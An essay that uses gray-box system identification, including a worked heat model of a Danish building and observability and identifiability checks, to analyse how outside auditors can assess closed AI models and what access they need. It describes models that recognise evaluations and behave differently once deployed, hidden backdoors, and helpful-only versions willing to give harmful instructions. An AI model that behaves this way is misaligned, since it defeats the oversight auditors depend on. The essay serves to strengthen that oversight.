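# Lessons from gray-box system identification for auditing partially observable AI models

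## How engineers identify a system they partly understand

System identification is the part of control engineering that builds mathematical models of dynamical systems from measurements. Lotfi Zadeh coined the name in 1956. A dynamical system is one whose present behavior depends on its past, such as a heated house, an aircraft wing, or a chemical reactor. Engineers record a system's inputs and outputs, then look for equations that turn those inputs into those outputs. They usually know some of the equations from physics but not the numbers that go into them, and they cannot put a sensor everywhere they would like. Methods for working from this partial knowledge are called gray-box identification.

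Someone auditing an AI model from outside the company that built it also has partial knowledge and partial measurements, so they might be able to use the engineers' methods. How much they can use depends on what the methods require, which is easiest to see in a system where they work.

### Inputs, outputs and hidden states

In a room with an electric heater, the inputs are the external quantities that affect the room, such as the heater's power, the outdoor temperature and the sunshine. The engineer controls the heater and can only record the weather, but both count as inputs. The output is what the instruments measure, here the reading of a thermometer hanging in the air. The state is the set of internal quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what the room will do next. It includes the air temperature and also the temperature inside the walls, which no thermometer measures,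 because warm walls keep heating the air after the heater is off. The parameters are fixed unknown numbers, such as how much heat the walls store per degree.

Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, write the general form of such a system as two equations. One gives the next state x from the present state, the input u and a disturbance w:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The other is the measurement equation, which gives the reading y that a certain state produces:

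y(t) = h(x(t), u(t)) + v(t)

The functions f and h stand for whatever laws govern the system and its instruments. Process noise, w, changes the system. If someone opens a door, for example, the room cools and every later temperature is a little lower. Measurement noise, v, makes one thermometer reading inaccurate without changing the room's temperature.

The difference matters most when the system is nonlinear. Schoukens and Ljung give the example y = (u + w)² + v. Suppose the input u is 3 and the process noise w has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The output would be 9 without noise but averages 10 with it, because expanding the square gives a w² term that averages 1. An engineer who treats w as measurement error will be off by 1, however many readings the experiment yields.

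Engineers collect the unknown parameters in a list θ. For any choice of θ, the model predicts an output ŷ(t|θ) at each time t. Engineers then look for the θ whose predictions come closest to the measured outputs, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences.

### How much the engineer knows beforehand

Engineers classify models by how much prior knowledge they contain. A white-box model comes entirely from known laws and separately measured constants. *Procedure for identifying models for the heat dynamics of buildings* (Bacher and Madsen, 2010) explains that a white-box model of a building requires detailed data on its dimensions and materials, such as a 3D model. A black-box model is a flexible formula whose coefficients come from the data alone, such as a regression of indoor temperature on weather and heating. It needs very little information about the building but also provides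 very little. A gray-box model takes part of its structure from physics and estimates the unknown numbers from data.

Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes a range of models from white, through "off-white" (complete physics with a few unknown constants) and several shades of gray, to black. Some gray models need very little physics. In one of Ljung's examples, an immersion heater warms a tank of water, and the engineer wants to predict the water temperature from the voltage. A linear model from voltage to temperature fails. But electrical power heats the water, and power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the engineer uses the squared voltage as the input to the same linear model, which then has a chance of working. Ljung's rule is to use only high-school physics and spend no more than ten minutes on it. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*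 (Aguirre, 2019) uses a broader definition, calling a problem gray-box whenever the modeler has any source of information about the system besides the measured data, such as a known symmetry or how the system behaves once it settles down.

A flexible black-box model can fit nearly any record, so it may seem odd to bother with physics at all. Ljung's argument for bothering is statistical. Let S be the true value of some property of the system and m̂ the estimate of it. The estimate would come out differently with another batch of noisy data; call its average over all such batches m*. Then

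average of (S − m̂)² = (S − m*)² + average of (m̂ − m*)²

The term (S − m*)² is the squared bias, the error from the choice of model set. The rest is variance, the scatter from the noise. A richer model set lowers the bias because some model in it will be closer to the truth, but it raises the variance because the fit has more ways to follow noise in the data. Ljung writes the variance as g(C)/N, where C is the complexity of the model set, g grows with C, and N is the number of data points.

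A formula by Akaike, which Ljung quotes for curve fitting, estimates a model's mean squared error on fresh data as roughly (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times its error on the data used for the fit, where d is the number of free parameters and N is the number of data points. With 100 points, the factor is 1.22 for 10 parameters and 3 for 50. So if a 50-parameter model has half the error of a 10-parameter model on the original data, its estimated error on new data is still higher (1.5 against 1.22 times the 10-parameter model's original error).

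Engineers use physical insight to rule out models they already know to be wrong, such as a model of a house in which heat flows from cold to warm. This lowers the variance without necessarily raising the bias. Ljung therefore argues for shrinking the model set as far as prior knowledge allows, but this works only while the smaller set still contains a good approximation of the real system. If the physics is wrong, the engineer has ruled out the good models, and more data will not fix that. Schoukens and Ljung warn that flaws in the physical part can corrupt the estimates of the physical parameters. One current remedy is to keep the known equations and add a small black-box correction for whatever they miss. Donati (2026), in *Physics-informed identification of nonlinear dynamical systems*, estimates the physical parameters and the correction together, so that the parameters do not have to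 compensate for the missing effects.

Gray-box models are also harder to fit. The search for the best θ can get stuck where every small change to θ makes the fit worse, even though a much better fit exists elsewhere. Ljung cites tests on fairly small linear gray-box models with six physical parameters, in which searches from random starting points found the best fit between 0% and 18% of the time. A poor fit is therefore weak evidence against the assumed physics until the engineer has tried many starting points.

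### The identification loop

The work is a cycle that starts with an experiment, in which the engineer chooses inputs and records outputs. The inputs have to make the system show the behavior in question. Aguirre gives the example of a driver who slows down for a speed bump. Slowing down keeps the suspension from responding, so the data would be useless for modeling it. An input that changes too fast is no better, because the system has no time to respond.

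Next, the engineer chooses the model set, which is the equations with their unknown parameters. The engineer then picks a fitting criterion, such as the sum of squared errors, computes the parameters, and validates the model, preferably on data not used in the fit. Schoukens and Ljung treat validation as a practical matter of whether the model solves the problem at hand and whether it conflicts with the data or with what is already known. Often the model is not good enough, and the engineer either revises the equations or decides that the data were insufficient and runs another experiment.

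Whether a model is good enough depends heavily on its use. A prediction model forecasts the next output from measured inputs and all the outputs so far. A simulation model computes the whole course of the output from the inputs alone. When readings are frequent, prediction can be almost trivial. For example, guessing that a room will be as warm in five minutes as it is now gives small errors but reveals nothing about the room. Schoukens and Ljung caution that a model that predicts well can fail completely in simulation.

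### A worked case: six days in a Danish house

*Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings* (Bacher and Madsen, 2011) applies the whole procedure to one real building. FlexHouse is a single-story, 120 m² office building at Risø in Denmark, with wood on the outside, plasterboard on the inside and insulation in between. It stands on piles and has computer-controlled electric heaters. For six days in the winter of 2009, the experimenters recorded five-minute averages of the heating power, outdoor temperature, solar radiation and indoor temperature, about 1,700 values of each. They combined readings from sensors hanging in the rooms into a single indoor temperature signal.

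The heaters switched on and off in a pseudo-random pattern uncorrelated with the weather, rather than following a thermostat. A thermostat heats most when it is cold outside, which makes it hard to separate the heater's effect on temperature from the weather's. The pattern included both quick and slow changes to cover the range of speeds at which the experimenters expected the building to respond.

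**What physics supplies.** Two facts carry the model. A body with heat capacity C warms at a rate proportional to the heat that flows into it, and the heat flow between two bodies is proportional to their difference in temperature:

C · dT/dt = heat flowing in

heat flow from body 1 to body 2 = (T₁ − T₂)/R

R is the thermal resistance. For a plain wall it equals the thickness divided by the product of area and conductivity, so thick walls of poor conductors have a high R. The second formula also approximately describes heat carried by warm air rising along a wall. It describes air leaking through gaps less accurately, and it fails for leakage once the wind exceeds about 5 meters per second. In their 2010 report, Bacher and Madsen cite earlier work that put leakage at about 30% of this building's heat loss. They knew from the start where the physics was approximate.

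A model with two heat stores, the interior (i) and the building envelope (e, the outer shell), looks like this:

Cᵢ · dTᵢ/dt = (Tₑ − Tᵢ)/Rᵢₑ + Φₕ + A·Φₛ

Cₑ · dTₑ/dt = (Tᵢ − Tₑ)/Rᵢₑ + (Tₐ − Tₑ)/Rₑₐ

measured temperature = Tᵢ + measurement error

Φₕ is the heating power, Φₛ the solar radiation, Tₐ the outdoor temperature and A the effective window area. The full model also adds a random disturbance to each of the two differential equations. This is the state-space form again, in continuous time, with state (Tᵢ, Tₑ) and inputs Φₕ, Φₛ and Tₐ. The parameters are the resistances, the capacities, the window area and the sizes of the noise. The measurement equation does not include the envelope temperature Tₑ, so the data reflect it only through its effect on the air inside.

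The simplest candidate model has one heat store for the whole building and one resistance to the outdoors. The fullest has five heat stores: the indoor air, the inner walls and furniture, the heaters, the envelope, and the temperature sensors, which take time to warm up. It also includes solar heating of the envelope and heat loss directly from the indoor air to the outdoors. Bacher and Madsen started with the simplest model, tried the possible small extensions, kept the best one if a statistical test justified it, and repeated this until no extension passed. At each step they also checked whether the estimates made physical sense, because they considered a purely algorithmic selection unworkable.

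For every five-minute step, an algorithm called the Kalman filter computes a model's probability distribution for the next reading, given all the earlier ones. Multiplying the probability densities of the observed readings gives the likelihood of the data under the model. A larger model can always match the likelihood of a smaller one that it contains, so the likelihood-ratio test checks whether it improves on that likelihood by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the extra parameters are useless, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. The value it exceeds only 5% of the time is then 3.84 for one extra parameter and 9.49 for four.

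| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Reported test statistic | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior only | 6 | 2482.6 | | |
| plus heaters | 10 | 3911.1 | 4121 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| plus envelope | 14 | 5517.1 | 4634 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| plus sensors | 18 | 5612.4 | 274 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| plus sun on the envelope | 19 | 5614.6 | 6.4 | 0.011 |
| plus direct path outdoors | 20 | 5614.7 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

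The last extension failed, so the 19-parameter model was selected. In the second extension, adding the envelope raised the fit score from 3911.1 to 5517.1, while adding the inner walls and furniture instead raised it to 5513.1. The model was clearly missing a slow store of heat, but whether that store was in the outer walls or in the inner walls and furniture made far less difference to the fit.

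The reported test statistics are too large by a factor of about 1.44, which is what using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones would produce. For the first two models, for example, twice the difference between the log-likelihoods is 2857, but the reported value is 4121. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusions for the first three extensions. For the sun on the envelope, the statistic should be about 4.4 and the p-value about 0.036, still under the 5% limit that Bacher and Madsen had set. However, they tried three extensions at that step and kept the best, and a common correction for this would triple the p-value and reject the extension. This matters little because the physical results with and without that extension are close.

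In the final model, the total thermal resistance between indoors and outdoors is 5.28 °C per kilowatt, so keeping the house 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors on a sunless day takes about 3.8 kilowatts. The total heat capacity is 4.36 kilowatt-hours per degree, and the effective window area is 5.75 m². After a lasting change in heating or weather, the slowest part of the response is about 63% complete after 19.3 hours. Nobody measured these properties directly; the estimates came from one indoor temperature, three inputs and some textbook physics.

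Some of the estimated parameters deserve more trust than others. The total resistance hardly changes across the models: 5.29, 5.31, 5.40, 5.38, 5.28. Even the crudest model, whose errors are visibly not random, gets it right. But the estimates of total heat capacity are 2.07, 1.67, 3.99, 4.32 and 4.36, so the crudest model's is too low by about half. Over a long enough period, the heat going in has to equal the heat leaking out, and that balance depends on the resistance, not on how the building stores heat. The heat capacity shows only in how the temperature changes from hour to hour, which a model with too few heat stores gets wrong.

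The estimates for the small parts are even less reliable. The capacity assigned to the interior falls from 2.07 in the first model to 0.09 in the last, partly because it represents the whole building in the first model, while later models assign shares to the heaters, the envelope and the sensors. Bacher and Madsen say the smaller capacities have no exact physical interpretation, though their sum stays between 1.03 and 1.08 in the three larger models. The model with interior, heaters and envelope puts the resistance between heaters and room at 93.4 °C per kilowatt, so each kilowatt of steady heating would need heaters 93 degrees hotter than the air. It also gives the heaters almost no heat capacity. Neither value is believable, but the data could determine their product, a reasonable delay of about eight minutes between switching on the power and the heat reaching the room.

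Two limits of the study matter here. First, Bacher and Madsen judged the models on the same six days of data they had used to fit them, by looking at the pattern of the remaining errors (largest in strong sunshine) and the agreement between models. Second, no sensor measured the envelope temperature. The support for that hidden quantity is indirect, because it rests on the fact that walls are known to store heat and that the model fits much better when it includes this storage.

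### The audit problem, and two meanings of "gray-box"

An AI model that a company hosts on its own servers gives outsiders a similarly narrow view. Auditors send text and get text back, but they can't see the network's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators to such queries and give them days rather than weeks. Some evaluators are starting to get more access, though most auditors will still have to infer what they cannot see. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. On November 16 OpenAI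 signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

In engineering, "gray-box" describes what the modeler knows, while in auditing it describes what the auditor may access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the term from security and software testing and uses it for limited access to a system's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. Auditors also disagree about what the term covers. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as gray-box access, while Casper and colleagues require white-box access for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)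 lists the model's written chain of thought under gray-box, but Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the term covers logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no model internals. Access to a system doesn't determine how much someone knows about how it works. Bacher and Madsen built a gray-box model of their house from only its inputs and outputs, which an auditor would call black-box access. Someone who holds every weight of a language model has white-box access but may still have no equations for how it comes to deceive a user. From here on, a "gray-box model" is one whose structure comes partly from prior knowledge and whose unknown parts come from data, and "gray-box access" is permission to see some of the internals as well as the inputs and outputs.

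## Listing what an auditor knows and can measure

An engineer first writes down what the experiment allows and what is already known. The list for FlexHouse, the Danish office building, is short. An auditor can draw up the same list for a language model that a provider offers through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests).

| | FlexHouse | Language model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
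| Inputs the experimenter sets | Heating power | Prompt text; sometimes sampling settings, tools and safety filters |
| Inputs the experimenter can at best record | Outdoor temperature, sunshine | The provider's own instructions to the model, documents that the system looks up |
| Signals the experimenter reads | Indoor air temperature | Text; sometimes the model's written reasoning, log-probabilities or activations |
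| Facts known in advance | Heat balance, flow of heat from warm to cold | How the network turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text |
| Facts taken on someone's word | An earlier estimate that leaking air causes about 30% of the heat loss | Model version, training data, results of internal tests |

The bottom row matters much more in the audit than in the building study. Bacher and Madsen estimated the building's resistance from their own data, not from the leakage figure. An auditor often has to trust the provider about which model is answering. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the evaluators' version no longer matches the released one. They also give an example of a fact supported only by a statement: OpenAI attested to METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's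 internal results.

It helps to note beside each such fact which findings would be invalid if it were false. METR's own measurements would still be valid if OpenAI's attestation were wrong, but they would all describe some other system if the provider had supplied the wrong model version.

### What plays the part of physics

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window holds the tokens it can take into account at one time: instructions, conversation, looked-up documents and whatever it has written so far. Together with the network's weights, θ, these tokens fix the probability of every possible next token. The system draws one at random, adds it to the context and starts again. In the engineers' notation, with x(t) for the tokens in the context and y(t) for the new one:

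y(t) = a random draw from the probabilities p(x(t); θ)

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by y(t)

The state here is a list of tokens, and the auditor knows exactly how it changes, at least until the context window fills up. The auditor can also read much of the list, whereas the wall temperature in FlexHouse is hidden. The provider withholds the rest, such as its own instructions or the model's raw reasoning.

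The random draw of each token acts as process noise. An unlucky token stays in the context and affects everything after it, much as opening a door leaves a room cooler for hours. The auditor reads each token exactly, so there is no measurement noise.

The probabilities come from a network that computes layer after layer of activations. Its last layer produces a vector a with d numbers, and nearly all current language models finish in about the same way:

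z = W · norm(a)

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_V)

The normalization, norm, rescales the vector to a standard size, so a and 2a give the same result. W is the output layer, a table of weights that turns d numbers into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an open model from 2019, d is 768 and V is 50,257. With d this much smaller than V, the logits cannot all vary independently. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out the size of a model's hidden vectors.

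The last formula turns logits into log-probabilities and loses any constant added to all the logits. In a three-token vocabulary, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, so an auditor cannot tell from the log-probabilities which set the network computed.

An auditor of a closed model usually knows the form of these equations but not the sizes or the weights, as is typical in gray-box modeling. Even the form is an assumption about the product behind the API. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists provider updates and hidden routing between models among the reasons behavior is hard to reproduce. If half the requests go to a different model, no single θ describes the data.

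### Why the architecture reveals so little about goals

A language model's equations have no parameter for honesty, whereas the equations Bacher and Madsen fitted had one for the thermal resistance they wanted to estimate.

Many companies keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can have the same vocabulary, normalization and layer sizes as the public version. An auditor who knows only the architecture then can't tell which version will explain how to make a nerve agent and which will refuse.

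This weakens Ljung's argument for using prior knowledge to rule out wrong models. Knowing the shape of the output layer rules out many models, since it makes most combinations of logits impossible. But it rules out hardly any of the behavior that worries an auditor, because a model that deceives its users can satisfy every equation above as well as one that doesn't.

Information about how the company trained the model is more relevant to the question. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, which covers training methods, code, data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. An auditor who learns that the training data rewarded flattery has a reason to test for flattery. Still, no known law predicts a model's goals from its training data the way the heat equation predicts temperature from heating power, and this information, too, usually comes from the provider.

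### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator's position on three scales. Model access runs from none through black-box and gray-box to white-box. Information runs from minimal through substantial to comprehensive for each of four subjects: training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. Time runs from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They combine the scales into three levels, each including the model access of the level before.

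| Level | Model access added | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions saved during training, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, switching safety filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, filter responses | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
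| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning toward any objective, direct access to filters | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Gradients measure how sensitive a chosen result is to small changes in each of the network's internal numbers.

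The access levels are useful for negotiation but too coarse for an inventory. Charnock and colleagues class some access to activations as gray-box, but they include activations only at AL3, not at AL2, the gray-box level. They describe AL1 as providing minimal information, yet it includes performance figures for safety filters, which count as substantial on their information scale. AL1 and AL2 also allow the same amount of time.

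The scales also interact. Extensive documentation helps little if an evaluator has only three days to read it. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule, because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. A backdoor (hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) may be very hard to find with queries alone, even for someone who has the whole training set.

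### What the EU Code asks for

The right-hand column of the table refers to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk".

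Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams get "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The appendix also gives 20 business days as an example of enough evaluation time for most risks and methods.

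The access required therefore depends on the meaning of "appropriate". The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these three phrases, and they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Their reading is useful, but the phrases describe ways to assess or reduce the risk, and the access must still suit that purpose. If the risk is that a model hides its intentions, and text cannot reveal them, a company could hardly defend black-box access by pointing out that its competitors offer nothing better.

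After release, the list is shorter. Measure 3.5 provides for free access to the most capable public version, the version with the fewest safety measures, and their chains of thought where these exist, but it does not mention activations. Measure 7.3 has companies describe to the EU's AI Office what access their outside evaluators received, so the gaps are at least recorded. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

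The Code is also used to assess companies outside Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses these two appendices to compare eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

### What evaluators actually receive

At the start of 2026, auditing was mostly black-box. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Companies had sometimes provided log-probabilities and fine-tuning, but the examples Charnock and colleagues cite are from 2023, so they only weakly support calling AL2 the current state of the art.

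Safety filters were an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with filter scores, details of the design and known weaknesses. Both companies wanted help finding holes in their safeguards, which may be why they shared so much.

In May, access still depended on case-by-case agreements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent. The fall pledges of employee-like access and OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors could move practice well beyond this. But a pledged signal belongs in the inventory only once the auditor can read it.

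### The dispute over deeper access

Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, wants outsiders to have deeper access to models. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post it wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, starts with the problem of evaluation awareness. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. An auditor reading its chain of thought can detect this awareness only if the model writes down its suspicion. When Anthropic examined the internals of one of its models, it found unspoken awareness about eight times as often as spoken.

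Apollo therefore asks for activations as a standard part of access, in addition to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safety measures. It also asks for steerable endpoints, which let an evaluator strengthen or weaken chosen patterns in the activations while the model runs. For an engineer, the activations would be an additional sensor and steering an additional input.

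Apollo's most persuasive demand is that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own safety team relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. A company that relied on a method in its own safety report would struggle to argue that the method is useless. Apollo's claim that training can suppress signs in the activations less easily than signs in the text is weaker, because the post offers no measurement of this. Apollo also does outside evaluations itself, so it has an interest in how much access evaluators get.

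The main objection is security. Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defense think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft of the model and accidental exposure. Changing the internals rates high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, real-world misuse and access that continues after it should have ended. Access to training data rates high for helping a rival rebuild the model's capabilities, which is the main worry about intellectual property.

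A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this access. It does not measure how likely the attack is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Ordinary queries also rate high for bypassing safeguards, so limiting evaluators to black-box access does not remove that risk.

The row for reading internals also groups weights with activations, and the theft it describes is mainly the copying of weights. Charnock and colleagues' example of accidental exposure also involves weights. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who receives a few activations through an API has no such file to leak. Some risk remains, because Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. But the case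 against handing over weights or allowing changes to the model is considerably stronger than the case against letting evaluators read selected activations.

Several proposals aim to let auditors use a model without possessing it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look for secure ways to give auditors more than query access. One technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of computer hardware.

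All this requires staff, and RUSI's matrix does not rate staffing costs. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with the right experience, or that those staff may have no time. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and a single contact person for the evaluators. Companies would still have staffing costs with both in place, and a longer evaluation may also delay a release.

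### Writing down signals instead of labels

The two sides label access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify much of what Apollo calls white-box access, including fine-tuning and reading activations, as gray-box. Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1 to AL3 but move the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2.

Like *AI Forensics*, which also dates from 2026, *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) uses "gray-box" for access that excludes the model's internals. It applies the term to knowledge of the business context, user profiles and rules around an application. A contract for a "gray-box audit" could therefore provide access to activations or a description of the application's business context.

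The table below uses measurement equations because they are harder to misunderstand. In them, x is the context, θ the weights, and aₗ the activations at layer l.

| Access | Measurement equation | Questions it might serve |
|---|---|---|
| Text | y = a draw from p(x; θ), possibly altered by a filter | Does the model do this at all, and roughly how often? |
| Raw chain of thought | The same draw, with the reasoning part of x visible | Did the model refuse, or was it unable? Does it write that this is a test? |
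| Log-probabilities | y = log p(x; θ), often only for the likeliest tokens | How likely is a rare answer? |
| Logits | y = W · norm(a) | How large is the output layer's input? |
| Activations, read only | y = aₗ(x; θ) | Does a pattern appear that accompanied deception in known examples? |
| Steerable endpoint | y = a draw from p after replacing aₗ with aₗ + c·v | Does behavior change when the evaluator weakens a pattern v linked to being tested? |
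| Gradients | y = ∂L/∂aₗ, for a chosen score L | Which changes would most easily cause a failure? |
| Fine-tuning | y = a draw from p(x; θ′), with θ′ the weights after extra training | Does the model have an ability that it doesn't show? |
| Helpful-only version | y = a draw from p(x; θ₀), with θ₀ the weights without training to refuse | What could the model do if it never refused? |
| Documents | None; they reveal parts of x or suggest what θ may have learned | Which tests are worth running? |

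The filter in the first row can mislead an auditor because a refusal may come from the model or from separate software that blocked its answer. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let auditors study the two separately. Letting auditors switch the filter off solves this without revealing any of the model's internals.

Log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a dangerous "yes" once in 10,000 times. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, one query would give −9.21 for "yes", which is the logarithm of 1 in 10,000. This works only if the API reports that token, and an API limited to the few most likely tokens might leave it out. It also works less well for a model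 that reasons before it answers, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning. The auditor has to sample many chains of thought and average over them.

Activations have a different weakness. The auditor can read them almost without error, but nothing in the equation connects them to deception. A thermometer is useful because physics relates its reading to the air temperature. For activations, the auditor has to estimate that relation from examples where someone already knows whether the model was deceiving, and hope it holds in the case under audit.

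Fine-tuned and helpful-only versions are different systems from the one the public will use, so their equations contain θ′ and θ₀ instead of θ. If a fine-tuned model can design a pathogen, that is good evidence that the original already had the ability or needed little training to gain it. It is much weaker evidence about how the original will treat its users, because the extra training may have changed that behavior.

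## Checking which questions the measurements can answer

Once engineers have listed their signals and equations, they can check without any data whether those signals could reveal the quantity they want. They assume perfect measurements and look for two different values of that quantity that would produce the same readings. If they find such a pair, sampling more often or for longer will not help, as Villaverde (2018) stresses in the review *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems*. They need another sensor or another fact about the system.

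An observability check tests whether the measurements can determine the system's state when the model is already known, and an identifiability check tests whether they can determine the model's unknown parameters.

### Can the outputs reveal the state?

Two states are indistinguishable if they lead to the same outputs from then on. A system is observable if it has no two indistinguishable states. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960 for linear systems, where a short calculation shows whether a system is observable.

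Suppose a system has two hidden quantities. At each step the first shrinks to 0.9 of its value and the second to 0.5, and the only sensor reads their sum:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 · x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 · x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

If the first two readings are 5 and 3.3, then x₁ + x₂ = 5 and 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 3.3. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 0.4x₁ = 0.8, so x₁ started at 2 and x₂ at 3. We can recover both starting values, even though the sensor measures only the sum, because the two quantities decay at different rates.

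The rank test generalizes this. Let A be the matrix that turns the present state into the next one, and C the matrix that turns the state into a reading. For a state of n numbers, the engineer stacks the rows C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable exactly when the rank of the stack, which is its number of linearly independent rows, equals n. Here the rows are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), which are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable.

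If both quantities instead shrink to 0.9 of their value at each step, the rows become (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), and the second is a multiple of the first. Starting values of (2, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5) all give the readings 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, so the engineer can learn only the sum of the two quantities.

The model of FlexHouse, the Danish office building, with two heat stores passes the test. How fast the indoor air warms depends on the envelope temperature. Someone who knows the resistances and capacities can therefore subtract the effects of the heater and the sun and solve for the envelope temperature, which no sensor measures.

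Even when a system passes the rank test, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the estimated state. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the rank is 2, but the first quantity is x₁ = (y(1) − 0.89 · y(0))/0.01. An error of 0.01 in the second reading therefore shifts the estimate by 1, while with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 it would shift it by only 0.025. Engineers measure this weakness with a matrix called the observability Gramian, whose small eigenvalues correspond to parts of the state that barely affect the output. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) describes the rank test and the Gramian for Mamba, a type of language model that carries its memory forward in a vector of hidden numbers. Mamba's matrices change with every token, though, so the simple rank test for constant matrices doesn't directly apply to it.

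A rank test based on the derivatives of the output works for nonlinear systems, but only locally. A sensor that reads x² responds to any small change around x = 2, so the system passes the test there, even though x = −2 gives the same reading.

### Can they reveal the parameters?

Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the second form of the check in *On Structural Identifiability*. They asked how much of a system's internal structure input-output measurements can reveal, and which experiments would determine its internal connections uniquely. A parameter is structurally identifiable if two different values can never give the same outputs, whatever the other unknowns are.

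The simplest failure needs only one hidden quantity:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b · u(t)

y(t) = c · x(t)

Suppose x starts at zero and the engineer sends a single pulse, u(0) = 1. The outputs are then cb, cab, ca²b and so on. The ratio of neighboring outputs gives a, and the first output gives the product cb, but the outputs don't determine b or c separately. If a is 0.8, a system with b = 2 and c = 0.5 produces 1, 0.8, 0.64, and so does a system with b = 1 and c = 1. No other input would distinguish them either. If the sensor's manufacturer states that c is 0.5, then b has to be 2.

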